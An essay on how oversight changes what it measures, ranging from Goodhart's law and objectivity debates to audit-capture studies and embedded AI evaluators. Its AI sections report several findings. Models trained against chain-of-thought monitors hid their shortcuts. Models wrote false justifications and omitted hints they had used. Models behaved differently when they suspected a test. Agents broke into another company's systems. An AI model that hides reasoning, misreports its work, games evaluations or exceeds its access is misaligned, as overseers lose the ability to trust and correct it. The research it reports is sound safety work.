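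The school could solve its problem, slightly absurdly, by randomizing its forecasts. It could publish a chance just under 50% for a random quarter of these pupils and exactly 50% for the rest. The quarter with the lower forecast would get tutors, and 80% of them would finish, along with 40% of the others. Overall, 50% would finish, so the forecasts would be right on average. But if the school published 49% for everyone, everyone would get a tutor and 80% would finish.

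Perdomo proves that accurate forecasts can be the worst available, even by the forecaster's own standard. In his example, the real chance of an event is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. A forecaster who randomly alternates between 50% and slightly more passes essentially every test of whether her forecasts match the outcomes, but she can't use them to tell which way a case will go. If she forecast 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time, and her squared error would fall from about 0.25 to 0.01.

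These results assume that the overseer's forecasts affect the outcomes but not the records she uses to make those forecasts. They therefore do not cover a company that changes its paperwork because it knows what the office looks for.

### Lucas, Goodhart and Campbell

Three well-known principles from the 1970s concern reactions of this kind, and people often treat them as one.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people take the policy into account when they decide what to do. For example, a tax office that audits 1% of firms may know how much income they hide, but it can't use that figure to predict how much they would hide if it audited 30%. This problem, known as the Lucas critique, can arise even if nobody manipulates a measure.

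Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. If a central bank restricts one kind of money because its quantity has risen and fallen with spending, people may switch to other kinds. The figure for the first kind is then a less reliable guide to spending, even if it is accurate.

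The psychologist Donald Campbell was concerned with damage to the work being measured. Campbell's law holds that the more a number is used in social decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. If a school's funding depends on test results, a few teachers may alter answers, and many more may drop music to practise old exam papers. Unlike the tax office, which can estimate its model again under the new policy, the school can't undo the harm to pupils who have already missed their music lessons.

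### Measuring AI models

AI developers have recently met both problems: a measure that fails under pressure and a subject that behaves differently in a test. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, usually with the help of other models, to check whether a model is using shortcuts to earn a good score instead of doing the task properly.

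Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. Before the penalty, the model takes shortcuts in 40 of 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them. Afterwards it takes them in 35 tasks and mentions 10. Someone who counted only the mentions would think that shortcuts had fallen by two thirds, when they had fallen by an eighth. The penalty changed how often the model mentions the shortcuts it takes, so counting mentions no longer measures the same thing. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that training can have this kind of effect. A little training against a monitor that read the reasoning made models more capable and better aligned, but with too much, the models kept cheating and hid their intentions.

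Written reasoning can be an incomplete record even without such penalties. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

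Some training pressure seems harmless, however. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes that a reward makes a model's reasoning hard to monitor when the reward conflicts with writing that reasoning out clearly. In one task, a model had to keep track of coin flips, and a conflicting length penalty forced it into abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with confidence. Penalties that didn't conflict with clear reasoning left it readable. An overseer might therefore ask of any target whether someone could meet it more easily by hiding something.

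Tests of behaviour have a related problem, because models increasingly recognise them. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites in its account of how it measures its models. They compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether models respect warnings with their behaviour in roughly similar real programming work. Depending on the model, they wrote that they might be under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of attempts in the test and 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

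All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect them to behave better when they suspected a test. Success seemed to depend a lot on what a model thought was being tested. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly identified the goal as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when it thought the goal was to resist malicious instructions, presumably because a warning can look like a planted instruction. Overall, 46.1% of attempts succeeded.

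Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Attempts that led to a wrong guess may also have been harder in other ways. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator can't correct for good behaviour under observation by just subtracting a few points, since the error may go in either direction and depend on what the model guesses. Her count of how often models suspect a test is also uncertain, because it comes from their written reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

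Realistic tests help, but a test that seems real to one generation of models may look staged to the next. OpenAI reports that its stronger models more easily notice artificial data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools, according to Infobae. Such replies can expose even a simulation built from real conversations. A change in score between generations may therefore reflect a change in behaviour, a change in how many models recognised the test, or both.

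### What an overseer can do about it

One response is to leave some measures out of the target. The licensing office could publish the measures that decide a licence and collect others only for its own information. Google does something similar with its monitors. It uses what they find to fix weaknesses in its training environments, but says "we avoid training directly against our monitors" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of that model's safety documents).

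Holding a measure back means giving up some of its uses. Developers who never train against a monitor lose the benefits that a little of this training would bring. But because it is hard to tell when models begin to hide their intentions, *CoT Monitoring* suggests that developers may have to avoid training strongly against the monitor, and calls what they give up a "monitorability tax". If a public office suspends a licence because of a private measure, it will normally have to give its reasons, which reveals the measure to the company. An office that never acts on the measure can keep it private but may see little reason to collect it. Indirect pressure can also affect a measure that is held back. Mowshowitz suggests that such pressure may be one reason why models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor even though developers avoid training on it.

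The office could also vary its measures. If it has ten possible checks and picks three at random each year, a company that prepares for only three has one chance in 120 of choosing the right ones. The company may then find it easier to run the plant properly. Secret tests of monitors, human or artificial, work on a similar principle. But variation makes results harder to compare, because a score of 80 after last year's 75 may only mean that this year's checks were easier. The office must also pay to develop and maintain ten checks while using only three each year. And variation achieves little if all the checks share a feature that reveals that they are checks, such as the same inconsistent simulated tools.

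Finally, the office can model the reaction and allow for it. In the example with e = −1.5, two forecasts are enough to find e. The office publishes 0 and sees a result of 10, then publishes 10 and sees −5. The result fell by 15 when the forecast rose by 10, so e is −1.5. The office can then solve θ = 10 − 1.5θ to get 4, which repeated refitting would never have reached.

This depends on the reaction being linear and not changing over time, and on the office being willing to publish a forecast partly to see what happens. With real data it would also need many more observations to separate the reaction from chance. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, contrasts two ways of modelling reactions. Work on performative prediction assumes that behaviour changes smoothly as the model changes, while other work starts from what people want. Perdomo and colleagues started from what people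 want in a simulation of credit scoring. They assumed that applicants want a low predicted risk of default and that changing their records gets harder the further they go. That gives a precise prediction of how far each applicant will move, but only if the assumed difficulty is about right.

The office's model of how the company reacts to oversight can also become outdated because the office uses it. This is the Lucas critique applied to the overseer's correction. If the company learns that the office adds a tenth to the reported number of incidents to allow for under-reporting, the company can start reporting a tenth fewer.

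## Can decision-makers still take an outside view?

An office that wants to allow for its own effect on a company has to count itself among the influences on that company. Philosophers and sociologists disagree about how detached anyone can be when looking at themselves in this way. Some regard detachment as an ideal that people can approach. Others hold that everyone has a particular standpoint and that people who claim to be detached are hiding theirs. Still others think that several people with limited views can together achieve some of the independence that none of them has alone.

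### Stepping back

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, treats objectivity as a method of understanding. To understand something more objectively, a person steps back from her view of it and forms a new view that covers both the thing and how she came to her first view. For example, a room may feel hot to someone who comes in from the snow and cold to someone who has just left a sauna. Each can step back and explain both impressions by the temperature of the room and of their own skin. The new view corrects the old ones, and people can repeat the process. Physicists have repeated it so many times that a creature with very different senses could share their account of the world, as long as it could reason and do mathematics.

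Overseers can step back in this sense without leaving the system. Nagel says that we place ourselves in the world we want to understand, so the new view includes the observer as one of its objects. A head teacher who writes "the class was quieter than usual because I was there" has taken a more objective view of the lesson without leaving the room.

Nagel also thinks the method has limits, because it sets aside how things appear from particular points of view, and those points of view are part of the world too. Pursuing detachment in the wrong place produces what Nagel, following Nietzsche, calls a false objectification. A hospital might record that a patient waited 47 minutes and treat this as the objective account of her wait, although it leaves out that she spent the time believing she was having a heart attack. Nagel's remedy is to think of one's own experience as one among many while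 preserving the subjective character of each. He compares this to thinking of space without a centre, and he expects the resulting view to remain incomplete however intelligent the observer is.

In ethics, Nagel distinguishes between values that anyone can recognize from an impersonal standpoint and reasons that apply to a particular person. For example, an inspector who has promised to protect a source has a reason to keep quiet that her colleagues may not share. Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) addresses how to reconcile the impersonal standpoint with the personal one.

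Decision-makers can find more practical instructions in two thought experiments. Adam Smith proposed in 1759 that people judge their conduct by imagining how it would look to an impartial spectator, who knows the facts but has no stake in the matter. John Rawls proposed in 1971 that people choose principles for their society as if from an "original position", in which they don't know what place they will have in that society and so can't tell which principles would serve their own interests.

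An inspector who has to decide whether to close a friend's restaurant could use Smith's method and ask what a well-informed stranger would think of her decision. Rawls meant his method for a society's basic institutions, but she could borrow it by asking what rule for closing restaurants she would accept if she didn't know whether she would be an owner, a cook or a customer.

Both methods can help with favouritism, because the inspector knows that the owner is her friend and can try to set the friendship aside. They help less with assumptions that she doesn't know she has, since the spectator she imagines will probably share them. Smith was aware of this danger, and pointed out that the ancient Athenians, including their philosophers, had accepted the abandonment of unwanted infants because long custom made it seem normal.

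### Everyone sees from somewhere

Heinz von Foerster wanted observers to appear in their own descriptions. He argued that someone needs a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a theory that claims to be complete must also explain how its author came to write it. He concluded that it is a delusion to think observations can be made without an observer.

The argument works against anyone who claims to describe everything. It is weaker against narrower descriptions, since a street map can be accurate without showing the cartographer. An inspector's report is an intermediate case, because she can leave herself out when she describes the width of the fire exits, but probably not when she describes how staff behaved during the inspection.

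Donna Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, makes a more political argument. She calls the idea of seeing everything from nowhere a "god trick", because it lets some people describe others without being described themselves. Dogs have few retinal cells for colour but a large sensory area for smells, insects have compound eyes, and neither sees the world as it is. Instruments don't show it as it is either. Haraway discusses an anniversary volume of the National Geographic Society, whose pictures of the outer planets make readers feel they are looking straight at the planets, although people had assembled the pictures from digital signals and enhanced the colours.

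Haraway argues that only a partial perspective can be objective, because others can question someone who admits where she is looking from. If an inspector writes "I measured the smoke at the gate at noon on a Sunday" instead of "the air is clean", readers have the details they need to object.

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann reached a similar view from a theory of society. In his account, modern society consists of systems such as law, politics, science and the economy, and each deals with everything in its own terms. He described this society as having no apex or centre, so nobody can see the whole from any position, and anyone who describes society only adds another description to it.

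Luhmann applied this to himself. In *Die Politik der Gesellschaft*, he writes as a scientist about political ideas such as sovereignty and democracy, which puts him outside politics but still inside society. According to *On Second-Order Observation and Genuine Pretending*, he saw theory as a kind of contemplation that has to take place within the world it contemplates.

Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* applies Haraway's argument to AI. The essay discusses headlines that said OpenAI's models had gone rogue and hacked another company, Hugging Face. By its account, OpenAI had removed the model's cybersecurity blocks and tested it on a machine with a live network connection. The headlines made a boundary judgement, a decision about what counts as part of the system under review. They counted the model and left out the people who had made these choices. (The systems theorist Werner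 Ulrich devised a list of questions for exposing such judgements.)

This criticism seems fair, but the essay then treats most talk of what the model did as a distraction. An investigator would want to examine both the model by itself and the wider system it is part of. Removing the blocks helps explain why the breach was possible, but it doesn't explain why the model attacked that company in particular, or show whether it would do something similar with the blocks in place.

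### Combining partial views

Luhmann also described how observers can correct one another. He defined observing as drawing a distinction and attending to one side of it. An accountant, for example, distinguishes payments from everything else, and while she does so she can't attend to what the distinction leaves out. Someone watching how she works can notice that an injury at the factory appears in her books only if the company pays compensation. Luhmann used the term "second-order observation" for observing how another observer observes, including what that observer cannot see.

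An observer is not on a higher level than the people he observes, because he has blind spots too. A doctor sorts people into ill and healthy, and an accountant may notice that he never asks what a treatment costs. Political Theology Network's *Niklas Luhmann* makes the same point about critics of political power, who expose rulers' blind spots while depending on blind spots of their own.

The philosopher Helen Longino argued in 1990 that objectivity belongs to scientific communities more than to individual scientists. In her account, a community is objective to the extent that it has recognized places for criticism, changes its views in response to criticism, shares public standards that critics can appeal to, and gives qualified people equal authority to speak. These conditions are useful because people can check whether a group meets them. An inspectorate that held a review meeting every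 month for years without ever changing a report as a result would meet the first condition but not the second.

Sandra Harding, another philosopher of science, worried that if everyone in a community shared an assumption, nobody would think to criticize it. Her "strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine their own assumptions as critically as they examine their subject, and to start from the lives of people existing research has neglected.

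The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew a related distinction between closed impartiality, in which a group is fair among its own members, and open impartiality, in which it also listens to outsiders. Sen counted Rawls's original position as closed, because everyone in it belongs to the society whose principles they are choosing, and he preferred Smith's spectator, who may come from anywhere. He also noticed that a decision can change who belongs to the group. For example, a town council considering 10,000 new homes can't hear from everyone affected by asking only current residents, because many of the people affected will become residents only if the council approves the homes.

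Haraway sees good reason to look from below, since people in subordinate positions are less likely to accept the god trick. But she warns against romanticizing their view, which needs as much critical examination as any other and isn't easy for someone else to learn. The advantage probably varies with the subject. For example, night cleaners may know which fire doors people wedge open but are unlikely to know when the sprinklers were last serviced.

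### What follows if nobody has a view from nowhere

One view can be better than another even if nobody has a view from nowhere, just as 7 is larger than 3 even though there is no largest number. Nagel's method suggests a way to compare views. One is more objective than another if it explains why things look as they do from the other, and the reverse isn't true. For example, someone who knows the temperature of a room can explain why it feels hot to a person coming in from the snow, but that person's feeling doesn't explain the thermometer reading. Some views can't be ranked this way, perhaps including the accountant's and the doctor's.

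Haraway also rejects the conclusion that all views are equally good. She calls this relativism "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally", which makes it another version of the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere. Police ask witnesses to a road accident where they were standing because some positions give a better view than others, and they give less weight to a witness who was behind a lorry.

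Haraway and others can claim from their own situation that all views are situated, just as a woman with a Scottish accent can truthfully say that everybody who speaks has an accent. Critics sometimes object that this claim requires the outside view it denies. They argue that if the claim is itself situated, people elsewhere have no reason to accept it, and if it isn't, it is false. This confuses where someone makes a claim with what the claim is about. The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that nothing is true beyond the place where somebody says it, since that claim would itself be true only in some places. Haraway doesn't go that far, because she wants faithful accounts of a real world that people can at least partly share.

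Haraway's argument still relies on some detachment. She can say that vision is partial because she knows something about how retinas, compound eyes and satellites work, and biologists and engineers learned this by stepping back from how things look to human beings. Nagel says physics began when people recognized that their perceptions are caused by things acting on their bodies, which is close to Haraway's premise. Nagel and Haraway seem to disagree mainly about how easily people forget that an improved view is still somebody's view, and less about whether people can improve on their immediate view.

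Adding observers helps only if they don't all miss the same thing. Five proofreaders who learned the same misspelling at the same school will all miss it, and their agreement may make the editor more confident that the spelling is right. Two proofreaders from different schools might do better, depending on how often they miss the same errors.

One difficulty for Longino's conditions is that a community could meet most of them while all its members shared an assumption. This also explains why Harding and Sen ask for particular kinds of outsider and not just more critics. But a group can't list the blind spots that all its members share, so it can't choose outsiders specifically to spot them. It can only look for people who differ from its members in ways that are likely to matter, such as where they trained or who pays them.

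### Can politics steer the rest of society?

If Luhmann was right about society, even a good view of the economy might not help a government direct it. He debated this with the political scientist Fritz Scharpf at a congress in Darmstadt in September 1988.

Luhmann held that each system sorts communications by its own pair of terms: legal and illegal in law, paying and not paying in the economy, government and opposition in politics. On this view, a ban on a pollutant matters in the economy only as a change in what companies have to pay. Politics can disturb the economy, sometimes with enormous effects, but Luhmann didn't count these effects as steering, because nobody can aim them. He thought politics could steer only itself. In *Politische Steuerung*, a lecture for a prize in Luhmann's memory, Mayntz and Scharpf (2005) recall his provocative comparisons of economic policy to the Hopi rain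 dance and of the welfare state to inflating cows to get more milk.

Scharpf's answer, which Hepp and Schmidt (2017) reprint in *Auf der Suche nach der Problemlösungsfähigkeit der Politik*, began with counterexamples. Companies protested against unleaded petrol but sold it when environmental policy required them to. Schools adopted the "new mathematics" in response to political intervention and later dropped it. Scharpf admitted that failures are more common than successes but thought a theory should explain when success is possible.

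In his view, Luhmann's theory couldn't do this because it had no place for people and organisations that act. A government deals with companies, not with "the economy", and a company has a legal department as well as a finance department, so its staff must understand more than one of Luhmann's languages. Politicians can learn these languages too. As Scharpf remarked, nobody has to speculate in currencies to work out how speculators will react to a decision.

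Mayntz and Scharpf later acknowledged that the same record of successes and failures permits opposite conclusions. Luhmann could treat the successes as chance variation, while they looked for the conditions that produced them. Evidence could still help decide between these approaches. Suppose that 30 of 100 government programmes achieve their aims, and that 40 deal with sectors dominated by formal organisations, which Scharpf expected to be relatively easy to steer. If the successes were due to chance, about 12 of them should be among those 40 programmes. If 24 are, and the pattern recurs in the next 100 programmes, chance becomes a poor explanation.

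If Luhmann was right, programmes should fail because politicians can't convey their aims across the boundary between systems. But Mayntz, who had studied German health care, attributed its resistance to reform more to political opposition from organised groups than to this difficulty. Groups that campaign against a reform have usually understood it quite well. Mayntz and Scharpf also cite research in which financial incentives had a considerably stronger effect on companies when governments combined them with persuasion, which would be odd if companies responded only to money.

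Luhmann could reply that he had never denied such effects. In *Politische Steuerung* (2020), a posthumous reprint with almost the same title as the lecture, he says that no one can steer a whole society or economy, but only because asking whether anyone can is the wrong question. But if he counts every success as a mere effect, no case could count against his thesis, and it becomes a definition of "steering". Berghofer, in a study of political steering, objects that Luhmann denies that governments can steer by simple cause and effect and then judges them by that standard. Most overseers would settle for much less, such as fewer accidents after a new rule.

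By 2005, Mayntz and Scharpf had moved some way towards Luhmann. They conceded that national governments had lost much of their ability to steer their economies, but they blamed political decisions, above all the removal of controls on moving capital across borders. International trade and investment had peaked just before the First World War, and governments then closed their borders so thoroughly that trade and investment did not return to that level until the end of the 1980s. Since governments have reversed this trend once, it is unlikely to be inevitable. The case for opening the borders came partly from economists, who explained their ideas to politicians. Mayntz and Scharpf mention a seminar that Oxford economists held with the British cabinet in the 1970s, which is hard to describe as two systems merely disturbing each other.

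Scharpf (1991) was closer to Luhmann on another point. He accepted that law, science, health care and the economy follow their own criteria, and that socialist states had crippled them by trying to impose political criteria directly. The legal scholar Gunther Teubner concluded that law should instead work on how organisations regulate themselves. On the whole, the evidence suggests that steering is possible, as Scharpf argued, but that people often underestimate its difficulty, as Luhmann argued. An overseer has to work out what her decision will mean in the company's terms, and a colleague who used to work there can help a great deal.

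### What the licensing office would need

The licensing office depends on the company for money, information and some of its ideas, and it also affects what the company does. An outside view would require something different for each of these four connections.

The office's financial dependence is the simplest to address. The office would need an income that stays the same when it suspends the licence, such as a tax-funded grant that the legislature fixes for several years. It can probably get this, although it will then depend on the legislature, which may have its own reasons for favouring the company. If the office still has to rely on fees, its officials could use Rawls's method and set the conditions for a suspension before they know who will breach them. But the office licenses only one company, so they would already know which company the conditions would affect.

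To get an outside view of the facts, the office would need evidence that hasn't passed through the company or its model. It could get some of this if hospitals that use the model reported its failures directly to the office, and if officials wrote their own first drafts. But only the company has the records of how it trained the model. Haraway's advice doesn't provide a better source, but it is still useful. Readers at least know what to doubt if a report begins by stating that the company chose the 200 records and that its model wrote the first draft.

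The office's effect on the company is harder to deal with. Officials would need to know how the company would behave without the licensing office, which they can't observe. They can estimate this roughly from the years before the office existed, or from a similar company in another country. They can also include the office in their description, as Nagel and von Foerster recommend. If the company has improved on every item on the office's checklist and on nothing else, the checklist is probably part of the reason.

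Ideas are the hardest case, because officials can't tell just by thinking which of their ideas came from the company. Suppose the office hires a former air accident investigator. She reads the report in which the model's draft mentioned a certain kind of failure in one sentence in an annex, and she asks why something that has happened 40 times isn't on the first page. The colleague who spent six years at the company now has to defend a habit he didn't know he had. Longino's conditions matter here, because if he can thank her for her comment and file the report unchanged, the office has gained nothing by hiring her.

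The investigator also has habits. She is used to looking for the chain of events that led to a crash, so she may miss a failure that consists of a slight bias in a million answers. A patient who received one of those answers, or the former employee, might notice something wrong. The office can therefore drop particular assumptions as different people point them out, but it can't establish that it has found them all. After a few years of reading the office's reports, the investigator will probably stop finding them odd.

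## Do inspectors stay independent when they work inside the organisation?

An inspector who works in a factory every day learns where the managers keep the records and what a normal week looks like. One who visits twice a year knows much less, and the managers can tidy up before she comes. But the resident inspector eats lunch with the people she inspects. She needs their help to do her job, and one of them may eventually offer her a better-paid one. Even without such an offer, she may come to see things their way. The legal scholar James Kwak argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that regulators take on an industry's views partly because they identify with the people in it or look up to them.

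Two careful studies measured how much an overseer's ties change what she reports. Neither covers inspectors who work permanently on site, and the evidence about them is patchier.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant used to choose its own auditor and negotiate the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the customer.

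Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that changed how auditors were chosen and paid. About half of the 473 plants, selected at random, no longer chose their own auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Soon after the audits, engineers measured the same emissions again at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

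The engineers also checked plants under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% did, and a suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

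Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the plants they hadn't chosen and that didn't pay them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The experiment changed the assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each one mattered. The auditors were also reporting a quantity that a second engineer could measure again.

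*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes another experiment that the same economists ran in Gujarat over roughly the same period, this time with the regulator's own inspectors. They doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, apparently because the inspectors already had some idea which plants were worst. The economists estimated that the visits inspectors chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. Choosing visits at random therefore wasted what the inspectors knew, although randomness had helped when it broke a commercial tie between auditor and plant.

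### Two supervisors for the same bank

In the United States, a state-chartered bank has both a state and a federal supervisor. The two take turns examining many of these banks every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare the ratings the two gave the same bank in examinations from the mid-1990s to about 2010. Both supervisors apply the same rules and the same five-point scale, and the bank can't choose whose turn it is. A consistent difference between their ratings must therefore come mostly from the supervisors.

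Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly undid these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital under federal supervisors. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government aid.

The study's tests suggest that state supervisors were more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. It found no evidence that they were hoping for jobs at the banks or acting out of other kinds of self-interest. A state official who makes a bank cut its lending in a town with high unemployment may know people who will lose work because of it. Concern for them is a respectable reason for leniency, although the bank failures suggest that leniency sometimes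 did harm.

Another study of these careers, *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), points to the same conclusion. It used published CVs to trace moves between regulators and private employers, and found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency, we would expect fewer to leave at those times, so banks may be hiring regulators because they understand the rules. Neither study can rule out individual favours, but they suggest that a ban on taking jobs in banks would have done little to close the gap between state and federal ratings.

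### Working on the site

There is fairly good evidence that attention from knowledgeable supervisors makes banks safer. The Federal Reserve spends more time on the largest banks in each of its districts, so a bank that is among the largest in its district may get more attention than a similar bank elsewhere. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared such banks. Those that got more attention held less risky loans and grew just as fast.

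Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a sudden loss of supervisors in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*. In 1983, the office that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its staff didn't go with it. Afterwards, the institutions it supervised took more risks than similar ones in other districts, and more of them failed.

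Neither study separates what supervisors learn by working in a bank from what they could learn by visiting it often. The evidence on the dangers of working there comes mainly from inquiries after something went wrong. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed supervisors at the largest banks, and after the financial crisis it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what its supervision had missed. In *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), Beim described staff who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. One reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job.

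Beim relied on interviews, and people explaining a disaster may find causes they would have overlooked in a good year. Part of the problem was also the New York Fed's own habit of seeking consensus, which examiners would have kept wherever they worked.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also kept examiners in the offices of the largest ones. After an outside review in 2013, it began to move many of them into its own offices. This reduces everyday contact with bank staff, but the OCC's experience with Wells Fargo, whose employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, shows that contact was only part of the problem. The agency's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found that OCC examiners knew in 2010 of 700 internal complaints about staff gaming the sales targets, but it found no evidence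 that they had looked into the cause.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its inspectors on site but rotates them. Resident inspectors work full time at US nuclear plants, normally for up to seven years at the same one. The limit is a compromise, because new inspectors need a long time to learn a plant. It didn't prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout. Deposits from such leaks were common in reactors of this type and people had got used to them, so an inspector arriving from a similar plant might have been used to them too.

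The best support for rotation comes from audits of working conditions in clothing and other factories that supply international brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, and when the factory paid for the audit. Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations. These findings are correlations, but they suggest moving experienced inspectors between sites, since replacing them with beginners would lose much of the benefit.

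### Evaluators move into Anthropic

AI companies began to admit resident inspectors in autumn 2026. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down and promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

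Later that month, President Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI among the signatories. Independent evaluation is one of the accord's four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it doesn't specify how to carry out the evaluations, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. A company could probably comply with a brief, narrow review, which would be much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

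In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It wants evaluators to see the evidence on the public's behalf and report what they conclude. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now have Anthropic's hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what it had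 to leave out. These terms appear in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which also describes two lower tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but subject to redactions |
| Third (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

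SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a new partner, but it makes the review a trial that Anthropic judges. Readers of a published first-tier report also can't tell what a rejected one would have contained.

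Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. The company withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

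Accenture, a consulting firm, has closer commercial ties to Anthropic. Its AI business, Faculty, was to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI. In December 2025, it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude, Anthropic's model. A bad report on Claude might therefore make it harder for Accenture to sell its own services.

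Anthropic justifies the partnership by saying that Accenture knows how organisations use AI. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. But a joint investment on this scale seems hard to reconcile with the standard of independence that Anthropic published a month later, even if Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's business.

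### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted assessors to judge whether its evidence supports its safety claims, and whether its teams keep to the conditions those claims depend on. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

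On 16 November, it named the first assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length, and they differ a lot between the four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are testing whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether models have tried to do so in internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice.
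- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
- Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

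Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but says Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He also points out that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI says in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

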